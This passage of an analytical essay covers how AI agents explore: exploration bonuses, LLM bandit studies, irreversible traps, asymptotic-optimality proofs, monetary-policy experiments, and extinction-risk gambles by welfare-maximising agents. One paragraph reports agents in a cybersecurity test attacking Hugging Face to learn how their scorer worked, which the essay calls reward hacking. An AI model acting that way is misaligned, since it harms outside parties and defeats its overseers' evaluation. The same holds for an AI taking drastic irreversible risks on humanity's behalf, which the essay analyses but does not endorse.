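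Information gain is hard to calculate, so designers often reward something easier to measure, such as the agent's prediction error. This is usually a reasonable substitute, because agents predict unfamiliar things badly and then improve. The well-known counterexample is a "noisy TV". If a screen in a maze shows random static, the agent can never learn to predict the next image, so it can stand in front of the screen and collect the bonus forever. A bonus for unfamiliar states has the same problem, because practically every picture is new. Even a screen with only 100 black or white dots can show about 10³⁰ different pictures.

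Information gain itself doesn't have this flaw. An agent that knows a coin is fair can't predict the next toss, but seeing the result doesn't change its beliefs about the coin. Likewise, Inq would lose interest in the television once it had learned that the static was random.

For an agent that runs public policy, the equivalent of the noisy TV would be a policy whose effects vary at random. If rewriting the tax code every January makes prices jump unpredictably, a bonus for prediction errors rewards the agent for causing this instability every year, even though it hurts people. An agent using the upper-confidence-bound rule would at least choose the policy less often after enough bad years, but the bonus for prediction errors never runs out, because the price changes remain unpredictable.

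Information-directed sampling, a method that Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2014, weighs information against what it costs. The agent looks for the lowest value of

(expected regret)² / (information gained about which option is best).

Each of the three policies for the health programme can be treated as a single step. Declining has an expected regret of 500,000 and yields no information, so its ratio is infinite. Treating everyone at once yields one bit for a regret of 600,000, and the trial yields one bit for a regret of 6,000. The trial's ratio is lower by a factor of 10,000, so the agent chooses the trial. The agent would have no reason to watch a noisy television, because static contains no information about which option is best.

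Information-directed sampling is the closest of the rules described here to the value of information, because it accounts for harm and counts only information relevant to the agent's choice. But like the value of information, it doesn't account for traps missing from the agent's world-models.

### Do present AI systems explore this way?

Large language models generally don't have these rules built into how they choose actions. Researchers who test them on exploration usually say they explore too little. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes short-sighted, greedy choices as the default for most models, although some prompts have produced better results from GPT-4.

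In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) gave bandit problems to three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model Google released in 2024. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 steps. With 10 options, the smallest model tried only 40% of them on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, the figure was about 25% for all three. With 20 options, even the largest models tried only 45%. They mostly stopped trying new options after about 10 steps and stuck with the best one they had found.

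Even a model that can work out what an optimistic rule recommends may not follow it. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the upper-confidence-bound rule, calculate the indices and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right option 87% of the time. But even when its reasoning was correct, it chose the best option among those it had already tried much more often (58%) than the one the rule recommended (21%).

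Greedy choices can be better when time is short. On the problems with 20 options, the two larger models had less regret than the upper-confidence-bound rule. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the 50-step limit, which is too short for the rule's exploration to lower its total regret.

They also fine-tuned the smallest model with reinforcement learning. Adding a reward of 1 each time it tried a new action raised the share of options it tried from 50% to 70% and reduced its regret. That is an improvement in a bandit problem, but the same bonus would be dangerous in a system whose untried actions included drastic ones, because it rewards every new action equally.

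More recent tests suggest that exploration in language models depends heavily on how people describe the problem. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice between three options that paid 75, 50 and 25 on average. They varied only the labels. In some runs the labels were random strings, and in others they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either in the right order or with the top and bottom labels swapped. The table gives the results for one scenario, recommending clothes, with no random variation in the payoffs. A regret of 0 means the model always chose the best option, and 1 means it always chose the worst.

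| Model | Random labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The upper-confidence-bound rule, which doesn't use labels, had a regret of 0.15. Qwen's regret was almost the same when the labels were meaningless, but it chose the worst option most of the time when the labels were swapped. OLMo never learned that the option called "Highest" was the worst of the three. Gemini was much harder to mislead, though its regret rose to 0.56 in the same scenario when the labels misdescribed the clothes.

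Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every payoff, so that the options paid −25, −50 and −75. This didn't change which option was best or by how much, but the models explored a lot more. An agent like this might experiment more if its designers reported welfare as lives lost instead of lives saved. The evidence is fairly limited, with only 10 runs for each condition, and Austin and colleagues say firm statistical conclusions would need more runs.

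Language models can also explore too much. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could tell when information was worth gathering. In their simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can guess which box it is or look inside a box first, but each look shrinks the prize by a known factor. Suppose that each look reduces the prize by 20%. A model that is 90% sure of one box should guess, because guessing yields 0.9 of the prize on average and looking first yields at most 0.8. If the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, guessing yields 0.5 on average, while looking until it is sure yields 0.72.

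The model followed the best policy in 23% of 100 cases without the probabilities, and in 94% when Ding and colleagues included them in the prompt. This gap overstates how badly the model reasoned, because nobody can calculate the best policy without knowing the probabilities. Still, the 94% result shows that even a small model can judge when information is worth gathering if someone supplies the numbers. It needed step-by-step reasoning to do this, and followed the best policy in only 20% of cases with reasoning switched off.

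On factual questions, where looking something up carried a penalty, the model did so about 98% of the time with its reasoning switched off and 61% with it on. With reasoning on, it was less accurate but earned a higher reward after penalties. In a programming task, Ding and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning on rewards that included a penalty for testing. It learned to always run at least one test before its first attempt, even when an attempt carried a much smaller penalty than a test.

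These results don't support the idea that today's models favour drastic experiments. However, the bandit tasks had no irreversible options and no population to harm, and none of the tests covered the most capable models of 2026.

Capable agents can go to extremes to get information without an exploration bonus or any concern for welfare. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not welfare maximisers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the attack as an extended form of reward hacking, in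 which a system pursues a high score in ways its designers did not intend.

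## What happens to an exploring agent when mistakes cannot be undone?

Bandit problems and ordinary mazes forgive a bad choice. An agent that experiments on a society can't count on that.

### The assumption that the agent can always get back

An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. A robot helicopter learning to fly, for example, can't recover by itself from a crash.

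Regret guarantees need some assumption of this kind. Suppose the best policy earns 0.7 per period and the agent falls into a trap where it can earn only 0.2. It then loses 0.5 in every later period, however well it behaves, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, cite a typical guarantee, in which regret over T periods is at most about

D × S × √(AT),

where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. D is the diameter, the expected time it takes to travel between the two states that are furthest apart, using the quickest policy. In an ergodic environment, D is finite and the average loss per period shrinks towards zero. If the agent can't get out of some state, D is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

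Bartlett and Tewari's own bound depends on how long the agent needs to reach the most favourable state, not on whether it can go back. An irreversible change isn't necessarily a trap. The eradication of smallpox, for example, was meant to be permanent, and nobody needs to reverse it. But these bounds still exclude environments where a wrong move can put the best outcomes permanently out of reach. The more recent *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) excludes them too. It describes an algorithm whose regret grows at the slowest possible rate in the long run, provided that some policy leads from any state to any other.

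(Terminology varies. Bartlett and Tewari call such environments "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for those where the agent can reach every state whatever policy it follows.)

Even when a way back exists, the agent may not know what it is. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent with two equally likely maps, which show different routes home from the same place. The agent is certain that one of the routes would take it home, but going to that place is still unsafe because it doesn't know which one. Similarly, a doctor who knows that one of two drugs is the antidote to a poison and the other is fatal, but not which is which, shouldn't treat the poison as reversible.

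### Resets and recovery

Designers can also make exploration safe by resetting the agent to a starting state at regular intervals. Without resets, small risks accumulate. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of entering a trap at each step, it has a 37% chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 steps and less than a 0.005% chance of avoiding it for 10,000.

Growing more careful over time may not be enough for an agent to survive. Suppose the risk is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. The chance of surviving n steps is then 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero as n grows. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving forever.

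In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured the effect of resets on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm learned to move objects around on a table, and anything that fell off was permanently out of reach. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended this way rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets and stayed at zero for agents with them. When Shaik and Venkataraman added a shelf within the arm's reach to catch the objects, the agents without resets pushed things off the table just as often but were never permanently stuck. This is good evidence that irreversibility, rather than the difficulty of the task, caused the failures. It doesn't show how common traps are, since the designers put them there on purpose.

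No one can reset a society, but it may be able to recover without returning to an earlier state. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, call an environment recoverable if, after any finite series of actions, the agent can still achieve the best long-run average reward. This condition is more realistic than ergodicity, because history never repeats itself exactly, but it is also very broad. An experiment that killed a million people would count as a recoverable mistake if later generations could live as well as they would have otherwise, because the long-run average would be the same.

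An agent that knows about a trap can allow for it. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 for each step it takes. A direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where somebody has a 1% chance of destroying the robot on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed, and its expected total never exceeds 8,910 points. Always taking the safe route gives a higher expected total if the robot has at least 23 trips to make. The average for a single trip is misleading because it leaves out the later trips that a destroyed robot can't make. An agent that knows about the crowd and adds up expected reward over the whole future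 avoids this error.

### Heaven or Hell

The problem is much harder when the agent doesn't know where the traps are. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with their "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which.

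Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per period. If the agent picks the left-hand action with probability p, it loses an average of p per period when that action leads to Hell, and 1 − p when the other one does. At least one of these losses is 1/2 or more, so over a million periods the agent's expected regret is at least 500,000 in at least one possible world. That regret grows without limit as the future gets longer. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because the agent learns nothing until it has made the only choice that affects its rewards.

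A safe alternative helps less than one might expect. Suppose the status quo is worth 0.5 per period and a single untried action leads to either Heaven or Hell. The agent loses 0.5 per period if it forgoes an action that leads to Heaven or tries one that leads to Hell. If it decides by tossing a fair coin, its expected loss is 0.25 per period wherever the action leads, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case expected loss.

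This limits what anyone can guarantee, but an agent can still choose. A welfare-maximising agent takes the irreversible step on everyone's behalf if it gives Heaven a probability of 51%, but not if it gives it 49%.

Guarantees require a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the existing assumptions into three groups, which are that errors are recoverable or the agent can be reset, that the agent has prior knowledge (such as a list of the actions that cause catastrophes), and that it has outside help. Some researchers, including Sunehag and Hutter, instead judge the agent only on how it acts from wherever it has ended up, so even an agent in Hell counts as successful.

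### An agent that tries everything

The best-known standard of this kind is asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0

in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. Here h is everything that has happened so far, V(h) is the discounted future reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V\*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. For weak asymptotic optimality, the gap only has to shrink to zero on average over time.

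Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an asymptotically optimal agent in a dangerous environment is bound to be destroyed or incapacitated. Asymptotic optimality looks like a modest demand, since it puts no limit on what the agent may lose along the way.

The proof makes a "No Heaven" assumption, meaning that no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching 1. The agent can still receive perfect rewards repeatedly, for example at every other step, but not nearly all the time.

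From this they derive a "try everything" lemma. Take any computable plan of any finite length, and any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out the plan from that situation infinitely many times. For a plan that takes a single step, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose the agent carries out the plan only n times, although it has endless opportunities to do so again.
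2. Consider a second environment that is the same as the real one until somebody carries out the plan for the (n + 1)th time. From then on, every reward is perfect.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way.
4. In the second environment, the best available value is 1 whenever the opportunity comes up. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays some distance below 1, so the gap never closes.
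5. The second environment is computable, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

The result for longer plans follows by induction on the number of steps. The argument holds however unlikely the second environment is. The agent may have released a toxic gas a thousand times with terrible results, but a world where the next release brings perfect rewards forever is still computable, and the agent has to do well in all computable worlds.

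One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

To prove the theorem, suppose some plan has at least a 1% chance of causing an event E whenever the agent carries it out in a certain recurring situation. By the lemma, the agent carries it out infinitely many times. The chance that E hasn't happened after j separate attempts is at most 0.99^j, which is below 1% after 500 attempts and approaches zero as j grows. So with probability 1, E either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities with any fixed chance of causing it. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically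 optimal agents, because E might remain possible on increasingly rare occasions.

If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself must have lost many other abilities too. Even a pen gives a person the means to do so, they point out, as staff at psychiatric hospitals know.

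The theorem covers Inq, the agent that goes on informative expeditions. Inq explores less and less often, but like the agent whose risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it doesn't cut back fast enough to be safe.

### Harm to other people

E can be any event, including an epidemic or the deaths of everyone in a trial. Rewarding the agent for total welfare doesn't protect people, because past losses don't affect asymptotic optimality. However heavily the designers penalise a death, the agent can incur the penalty and still be optimal from then on.

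But E can also be the discovery of a cure for cancer, since the lemma applies to good and bad plans alike. The order of events matters a great deal, and the theorem does not determine it. If people shut the agent down after its first disaster, both further disasters and any cure it might have found become inaccessible.

An event can also become inaccessible because somebody takes away the agent's means of causing it. An agent without access to a laboratory or to anyone who works in one may have no way to start an epidemic. This would satisfy the theorem without hurting anybody, but it would probably also stop the agent from developing vaccines.

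The theorem also does not establish when disaster would occur. An agent that tried a plan at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would try it infinitely many times. If each attempt carried a 1% risk of disaster, the cumulative chance would pass 50% at the 69th attempt, at step 10⁶⁹. At one step per second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. The proof does not show that real agents would explore this slowly, or that disaster would come within a human lifetime.

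The demand to do well in every computable environment is even less realistic. In the comments on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post by one of the paper's authors, a reader objected that these include worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that somebody who knows they won't change can get good results without exploring so exhaustively. The author agreed that we can be pretty sure about the laws of physics, but replied that more ordinary uncertainty still forces an agent either to forgo knowledge or to risk destroying itself.

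I think both are right. The proof only works if the agent takes seriously a world where the next attempt brings perfect rewards, no matter how many attempts have failed. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent doesn't do this if it has only ten world-models, since it stops testing new ones after at most nine failures, but even one failure can kill it.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a probability to each possible world, so it can decide that another attempt isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues show this with an example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 at first, but may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown step. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the switch never happens, and a chance of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) that it happens at step i, which is 25% for step 0. Each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous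 step's, and values are on a scale from 0 to 1.

Choosing action 0 forever is worth 0.5. If the agent tries action 1 at step 0, it has a 25% chance of finding a reward of 1 that lasts forever. Otherwise it gets nothing for one step and can then go back to action 0, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The try is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting point up to step 100, and the probability that action 1 will never pay rises to 102/103, or about 99%. Even if we generously assume that the agent gets the full value of 1 in all the remaining cases, another try is worth at most

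102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 does start yielding reward at step 200, the agent will miss out on half of the possible reward forever. The agent isn't asymptotically optimal, but its decision was right given its beliefs.

How soon the agent gives up depends on its patience. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 would be enough to make it stop. If each step counted for 99.9% as much as the one before, a failed try would lose far less relative to the future, and the calculation would rule out further tries only after a failure at step 999 or later. An agent that cares about the welfare of distant generations would therefore keep exploring much longer than an impatient one. Where mistakes can be undone, enough patience can even remove the conflict with long-run optimality. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal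 Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that if some policy can approach the best average reward in every environment of a given class, a Bayesian agent that plans far enough ahead can too.

The example has no traps, since the agent loses only half a unit when a try fails. Suppose instead that a single failure reduced all later rewards to zero. Trying action 1 at step 0 would then be worth 0.25, and waiting would never raise the value of a first try to 0.5, so the agent would never try it, however patient it was. But if the agent started out 60% sure that action 1 would yield reward immediately, trying it would be worth 0.6, and the agent would accept a 40% chance of losing all later rewards.

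A reader of the post asked why the paper didn't conclude that we should build Bayes-optimal agents. The author replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior beliefs, and that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. The trade-off between learning and staying safe remains, and a Bayesian agent won't necessarily strike the right balance. The author would rather that agents didn't explore at all and left exploration to a person or another trusted entity.

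## Would a full expected-welfare calculation still favour drastic experiments?

An ideal planner could work out the full value of every experiment, so it would not need exploration bonuses. It would still often stop experimenting before it knew the truth.

### Settling for the worse option

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a shop that can charge either of two prices but doesn't know how many customers will buy at each. The shop learns about a price only by charging it. Even if it experiments optimally, it may end up charging the less profitable price forever.

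The Bayesian agent that gave up after one failed try was in a similar position. A medical example shows how often such an agent is wrong. Suppose a standard treatment works half the time and a new one works either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal probability. Each success with the new treatment doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. Using the standard treatment gives the agent no information about the new one, so an agent that goes back to it has no reason to switch again.

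If each patient counts for 99% as much as the one before, the best plan is to give up on the new treatment when its failures outnumber its successes by five. By then the agent thinks there is a 1 in 33 chance that the new treatment is better. If it is better, there is a 1 in 32 chance that it will fall five behind at some point, after which nobody will get it again. The agent accepts this risk from the start, because ruling it out would mean giving too many people a treatment that is probably worse.

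An agent that gives later patients more weight makes this mistake less often. If each patient counts for 90% as much as the one before, the agent gives up when the new treatment is two behind, and it abandons a better treatment a quarter of the time. At 99.9%, it waits until the treatment is eight behind, and the chance falls to 1 in 256. The chance never reaches zero if later patients count for less than earlier ones.

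Unlike the upper-confidence-bound rule, an ideal planner can permanently abandon a drastic programme with a terrible record. This is reassuring about experiments that have already gone badly, but it leaves open whether the planner would start a drastic experiment in the first place.

### Waiting for the answer, or acting to get it

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, described a reason for a planner to hold back. If information will arrive anyway, keeping options open until it does has extra value. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

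Suppose a government can drain a wetland to build homes, and nobody could restore the wetland afterwards. The homes bring 2 units of welfare in the first decade. The government thinks it equally likely that they will then add another 10 units because the ground is stable or reduce welfare by 8 because it floods. Draining now is therefore worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 3 units. Waiting a decade and then draining would forgo the first 2 units and be worth only 1.

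A government that expected to learn nothing would drain the wetland now. But suppose geologists will find out within the decade whether the ground is stable. The government can then wait and drain only if the news is good, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 units. The prospect of information raises the value of waiting from 1 to 5, while draining now is still worth 3.

Miller and Lad pointed out in 1984 that the chance to learn can instead favour irreversible development when the development itself produces the information. Suppose a flood would cause a loss of 16 units instead of 8, and the only way to find out about the ground is to drain some of it. Draining the whole wetland now would be worth −1, so a government that couldn't learn would leave it alone. But if draining a tenth of the wetland would be enough to find out, draining that tenth loses an expected 0.1 units and gives the government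 a 50% chance of gaining 9 units from the rest. This plan is worth 4.4 units, so it is better than leaving the wetland alone.

The reversal depends on the agent still having a relevant decision to make after it sees the results. If the government had to drain the whole wetland or none of it, it would discover the floods too late to do anything about them, and the information would be worthless. Similarly, the results of an experiment that permanently changes the whole atmosphere might help with some other decision, but they can't help the agent decide whether to change the atmosphere. So the reversal gives a planner a reason to sacrifice one wetland, or part of one, but much less reason to risk something irreplaceable.

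### Experiments on an economy

Central banks face a milder version of this problem. They affect everyone in a country, they can't run a control group, and they disagree about how the economy works. Economists have calculated how much a central bank would gain by varying its policy in order to learn.

In a 2005 draft of *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (published in 2007), Cogley, Colacito and Sargent gave a policymaker two models of inflation and unemployment. In the first, which they associate with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, an extra percentage point of inflation in a quarter lowers unemployment by about 0.28 points in that quarter. In the second, which follows Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment. The public expects whatever inflation the policymaker plans, so planned inflation has no effect on unemployment. The two models fit American data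 from 1948 to early 1963 almost equally well, but they imply very different policies.

Each quarter's loss is half of

(unemployment gap)² + λ × (planned inflation)²,

where the gap is the distance of unemployment from its natural rate, and λ says how much the policymaker cares about inflation. Cogley and colleagues set λ at 0.1, so that the policymaker cared mostly about unemployment, and counted each quarter for 99.5% as much as the one before.

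They then compared two policymakers. One, the experimenter, takes into account that its choices will affect what it learns. The other plans as if its beliefs would never change, although it updates them every quarter when new figures arrive. Any difference in their results comes from deliberate experimentation.

Experimenting lowered the expected total loss by no more than about half a percent. Under the formula, this is worth at most about as much as eliminating a permanent gap of 0.05 percentage points between unemployment and its natural rate.

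The table shows the median number of quarters it took for the policymaker's belief to come within one percentage point of the truth when unemployment started at its natural rate.

| True model | Initial probability of Samuelson and Solow's model | With experiments | Without experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson and Solow | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 50% | 87 | 93 |
| Samuelson and Solow | 1% | 247 | 267 |
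| Lucas | 99% | 97 | 107 |

Across all the cases Cogley and colleagues tried, experiments shortened the wait by about two years, or 10%. They added little because random shocks to the economy already served as natural experiments. A policymaker who leans towards Samuelson and Solow's model also raises and lowers inflation in response to unemployment, and so learns about the trade-off unintentionally. One who is nearly sure of Lucas's model keeps inflation close to zero, which reveals very little, so the third row of the table has the longest waits, at more than 60 years.

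The best experiments were also modest. The experimenter planned somewhat higher inflation when unemployment was high and somewhat lower inflation when it was low. A policymaker who began to doubt the trade-off did not test Lucas's theory by suddenly cutting inflation to zero.

The gain from experiments depends on how much the policymaker dislikes inflation. It rose considerably when λ, the weight on inflation, went from 0.1 to 1, because a policymaker who dislikes inflation more normally varies it less and so has more to learn from experiments. At λ = 16 the gain was very small again, because the policymaker then disliked inflation too much to use it as a tool. In some cases where Lucas's model was true, average inflation over ten years was as much as 40% higher without experiments.

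Alan Blinder and Robert Lucas, both well-known economists, opposed such experiments altogether. Blinder wrote in 1998 that you do not experiment on a real economy "solely to sharpen your econometric estimates". Lucas thought grand social experiments were "best admired at a distance", and that economists should have some confidence in the parts of a programme before trying it on their neighbours.

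Cogley and colleagues suggest that Blinder and Lucas may have suspected that both models were wrong. An experiment that distinguishes perfectly between two false models could still lead to a bad policy. Good experiments are also difficult to design, and many badly designed ones would be worse than none. Lucas's remark about the neighbours also raises the question of who should bear the burden of gaining the knowledge, which would remain even with more accurate models.

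The study is good evidence that a planner may have little reason to experiment on a system it already observes every day. It is weaker evidence about untried interventions, for which there may be no natural experiments to learn from. The gains from experimenting were small even though neither model contains a trap, a state from which the policymaker cannot recover. In Samuelson and Solow's model, for example, an unemployment gap shrinks by about 60% within a year if inflation stays at zero and no new shocks arrive.

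### Doubts about the models

Cogley, Colacito and colleagues (2008) returned to the problem with Lars Hansen in *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*. This time, the policymaker feared that each model might be wrong, and that the probabilities it gave the models might be wrong too. They found that protecting against errors in the models changes the best policy differently from protecting against errors in the probabilities.

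The untested health programme shows why the distinction matters. The trial on 10,000 people was worth 494,000 units when the programme had a 50% chance of being good. If the agent fears that the chance is 30%, the trial is still worth 291,600. But if it keeps the 50% and fears that a bad programme would harm each subject by 100 units rather than the 1.2 in its model, the trial is worth nothing, because the expected harm to the subjects cancels the expected benefit to everyone else.

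An ordinary expected-welfare calculation can also favour caution without any special rule for doubt. Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, asked why the Federal Reserve took so long to bring inflation down after the evidence favoured doing so. In their account, a central bank weighs three models by their probabilities. A model it considers unlikely can still stop it from changing course if that model predicts a calamity, just as a 1% chance of a trap was enough to call off the health trial.

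Central bankers have mostly avoided the issue. In *A Bayesian approach to optimal monetary policy with parameter and model uncertainty*, Cogley, de Paoli and colleagues (2011) looked for a good interest-rate rule across four models of the British economy, but left out experiments. This simplified the calculation, and earlier work had found the loss to be small. They also noted that many policymakers consider experimenting with an economy hazardous or unethical.

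### Gambling with a long future

An agent that makes decisions for all of humanity might affect people for millions of years, whereas a central bank's mistakes might last a few years. Even so much future welfare may not be enough to justify a drastic experiment.

Let W be the total welfare of the future if the agent does nothing. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of raising W by 5% and a 1% chance of destroying all of it. The expected gain is 0.10 × 0.05 × W, or 0.5% of W, and the expected loss is 1% of W, so on average the experiment loses 0.5% of W, however large W is.

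A larger population made the trial of the health programme more attractive because the harm was limited to the 10,000 subjects while the benefit grew with the population. Here the harm grows as fast as the benefit, so the experiment needs a better chance of success, a larger proportional gain or a smaller risk of ruin to be worth running.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes a similar comparison between risk and delay. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives.

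On a total view, which counts all welfare equally whenever it occurs and whoever it belongs to, safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose only about 1% of a billion-year future. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The conclusion holds even if nobody ever leaves Earth. If 10 billion people were alive at any time and each lived for 100 years, a billion years would contain 10¹⁷ lives. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 billion lives, as many as cancer would kill in about 11,000 years at the present rate. An agent that took the total view would rather wait thousands of years for a cure than take that risk to get it at once.

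However, safety here means the safety of the species, which may not protect the people in an experiment. Suppose an experiment would kill a million people, carry no risk of extinction, and bring the settlement of the supercluster forward by one second. By Bostrom's most conservative figures, it would create at least 10 million lives for each one it took. Bostrom doesn't propose such an experiment, but it would be justified on a strict total view unless the killing had bad enough side effects, such as a war.

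The same view would favour deadly experiments that made extinction slightly less likely. On Earth alone, lowering the risk by one in a billion would be worth 100 million lives. Nobody can estimate so small a change with any confidence, so the agent might kill real people based on a guess.

### People now alive and people who come later

The calculation changes if the agent cares only about people who already exist. On this person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of the people it kills, but not because it prevents later generations from being born. In 2003 Bostrom estimated the loss at about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. He called this a very large disaster, though comparable with poverty, hunger and disease.

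There may also be more to gain from haste. If future technology could extend life enormously, anyone who died before it arrived would miss out. A planner that took the total view could regard a century's delay as trivial, but nearly everyone alive today would die before it ended.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that existing people should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. A much simpler calculation than his shows why. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, and a new technology would either kill them immediately or give them 1,000 years. Using it raises their life expectancy if the chance of death is below 96%. If each extra year is worth less to them than the last, with the value of a life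 growing as the square root of its length, the limit falls to 80%.

Bostrom's models allow for this kind of diminishing value, and for progress in safety during a delay. For many settings, the best plan is to develop a capable system quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. He had also meant to analyse the view that prioritises preventing extinction, but left it for later work, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't retract his 2003 argument for caution. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

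*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it calls any such figure very speculative. Selfish people who valued their own survival would rationally accept a higher risk. So two agents could agree about every probability and still disagree about whether to go ahead, if only one counts people who haven't been born.

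Discounting, which means giving less weight to welfare the later it occurs, can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent could double everyone's welfare at once by a method that might cause extinction, or achieve the same thing safely in 50 years. If welfare is otherwise constant, it should choose the fast method when the risk of extinction is below

(1 − e^(−50δ))/2,

where δ is the annual discount rate. The table gives this limit for several rates, along with the value of the whole future measured in years of present welfare. With no discounting, the future is assumed to last a billion years.

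| Annual discount rate | Value of the future, in years | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 1 in 40 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 46% |

At a discount rate of 1%, a billion years of human history is worth no more than the next century would be without discounting. An agent with this discount rate therefore has relatively little to lose from extinction, and it gives up a lot by waiting 50 years.

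Discounting can also justify an experiment whose harm would come late. The gamble with a 10% chance of a 5% gain is not worth taking at any discount rate if the gain and the destruction would both start immediately. But if the destruction would come a century later, an annual rate of 1% reduces the expected loss from 1% of W to about 0.37%. The expected gain is still about 0.5%, so the agent goes ahead.

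An impatient agent is less willing to run a long series of careful trials, but more willing to take a shortcut that brings the benefits forward and leaves the worst risks to people in the distant future.

### Indifference to risk

An agent that maximises expected total welfare is risk-neutral, so it is indifferent between a million units of welfare for certain and a 1% chance of 100 million. It still turns down the gamble that loses half a percent of the future on average. But if success raised W by 20% instead of 5%, the expected gain would be 2% and the expected loss would still be 1%, so the agent would accept.

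If the agent gets the same offer again, it accepts again. After 100 such experiments with gains that compound, expected welfare is 2.7 times its starting level, and the chance that anyone survives is 37%. After 1,000, expected welfare is about 21,000 times its starting level, and the chance that anyone survives is about 1 in 23,000. Expected welfare rises because, in the rare cases where people survive, they are on average nearly 500 million times better off. Adding up expected welfare over the whole series doesn't make the agent stop, because each experiment raises the total.

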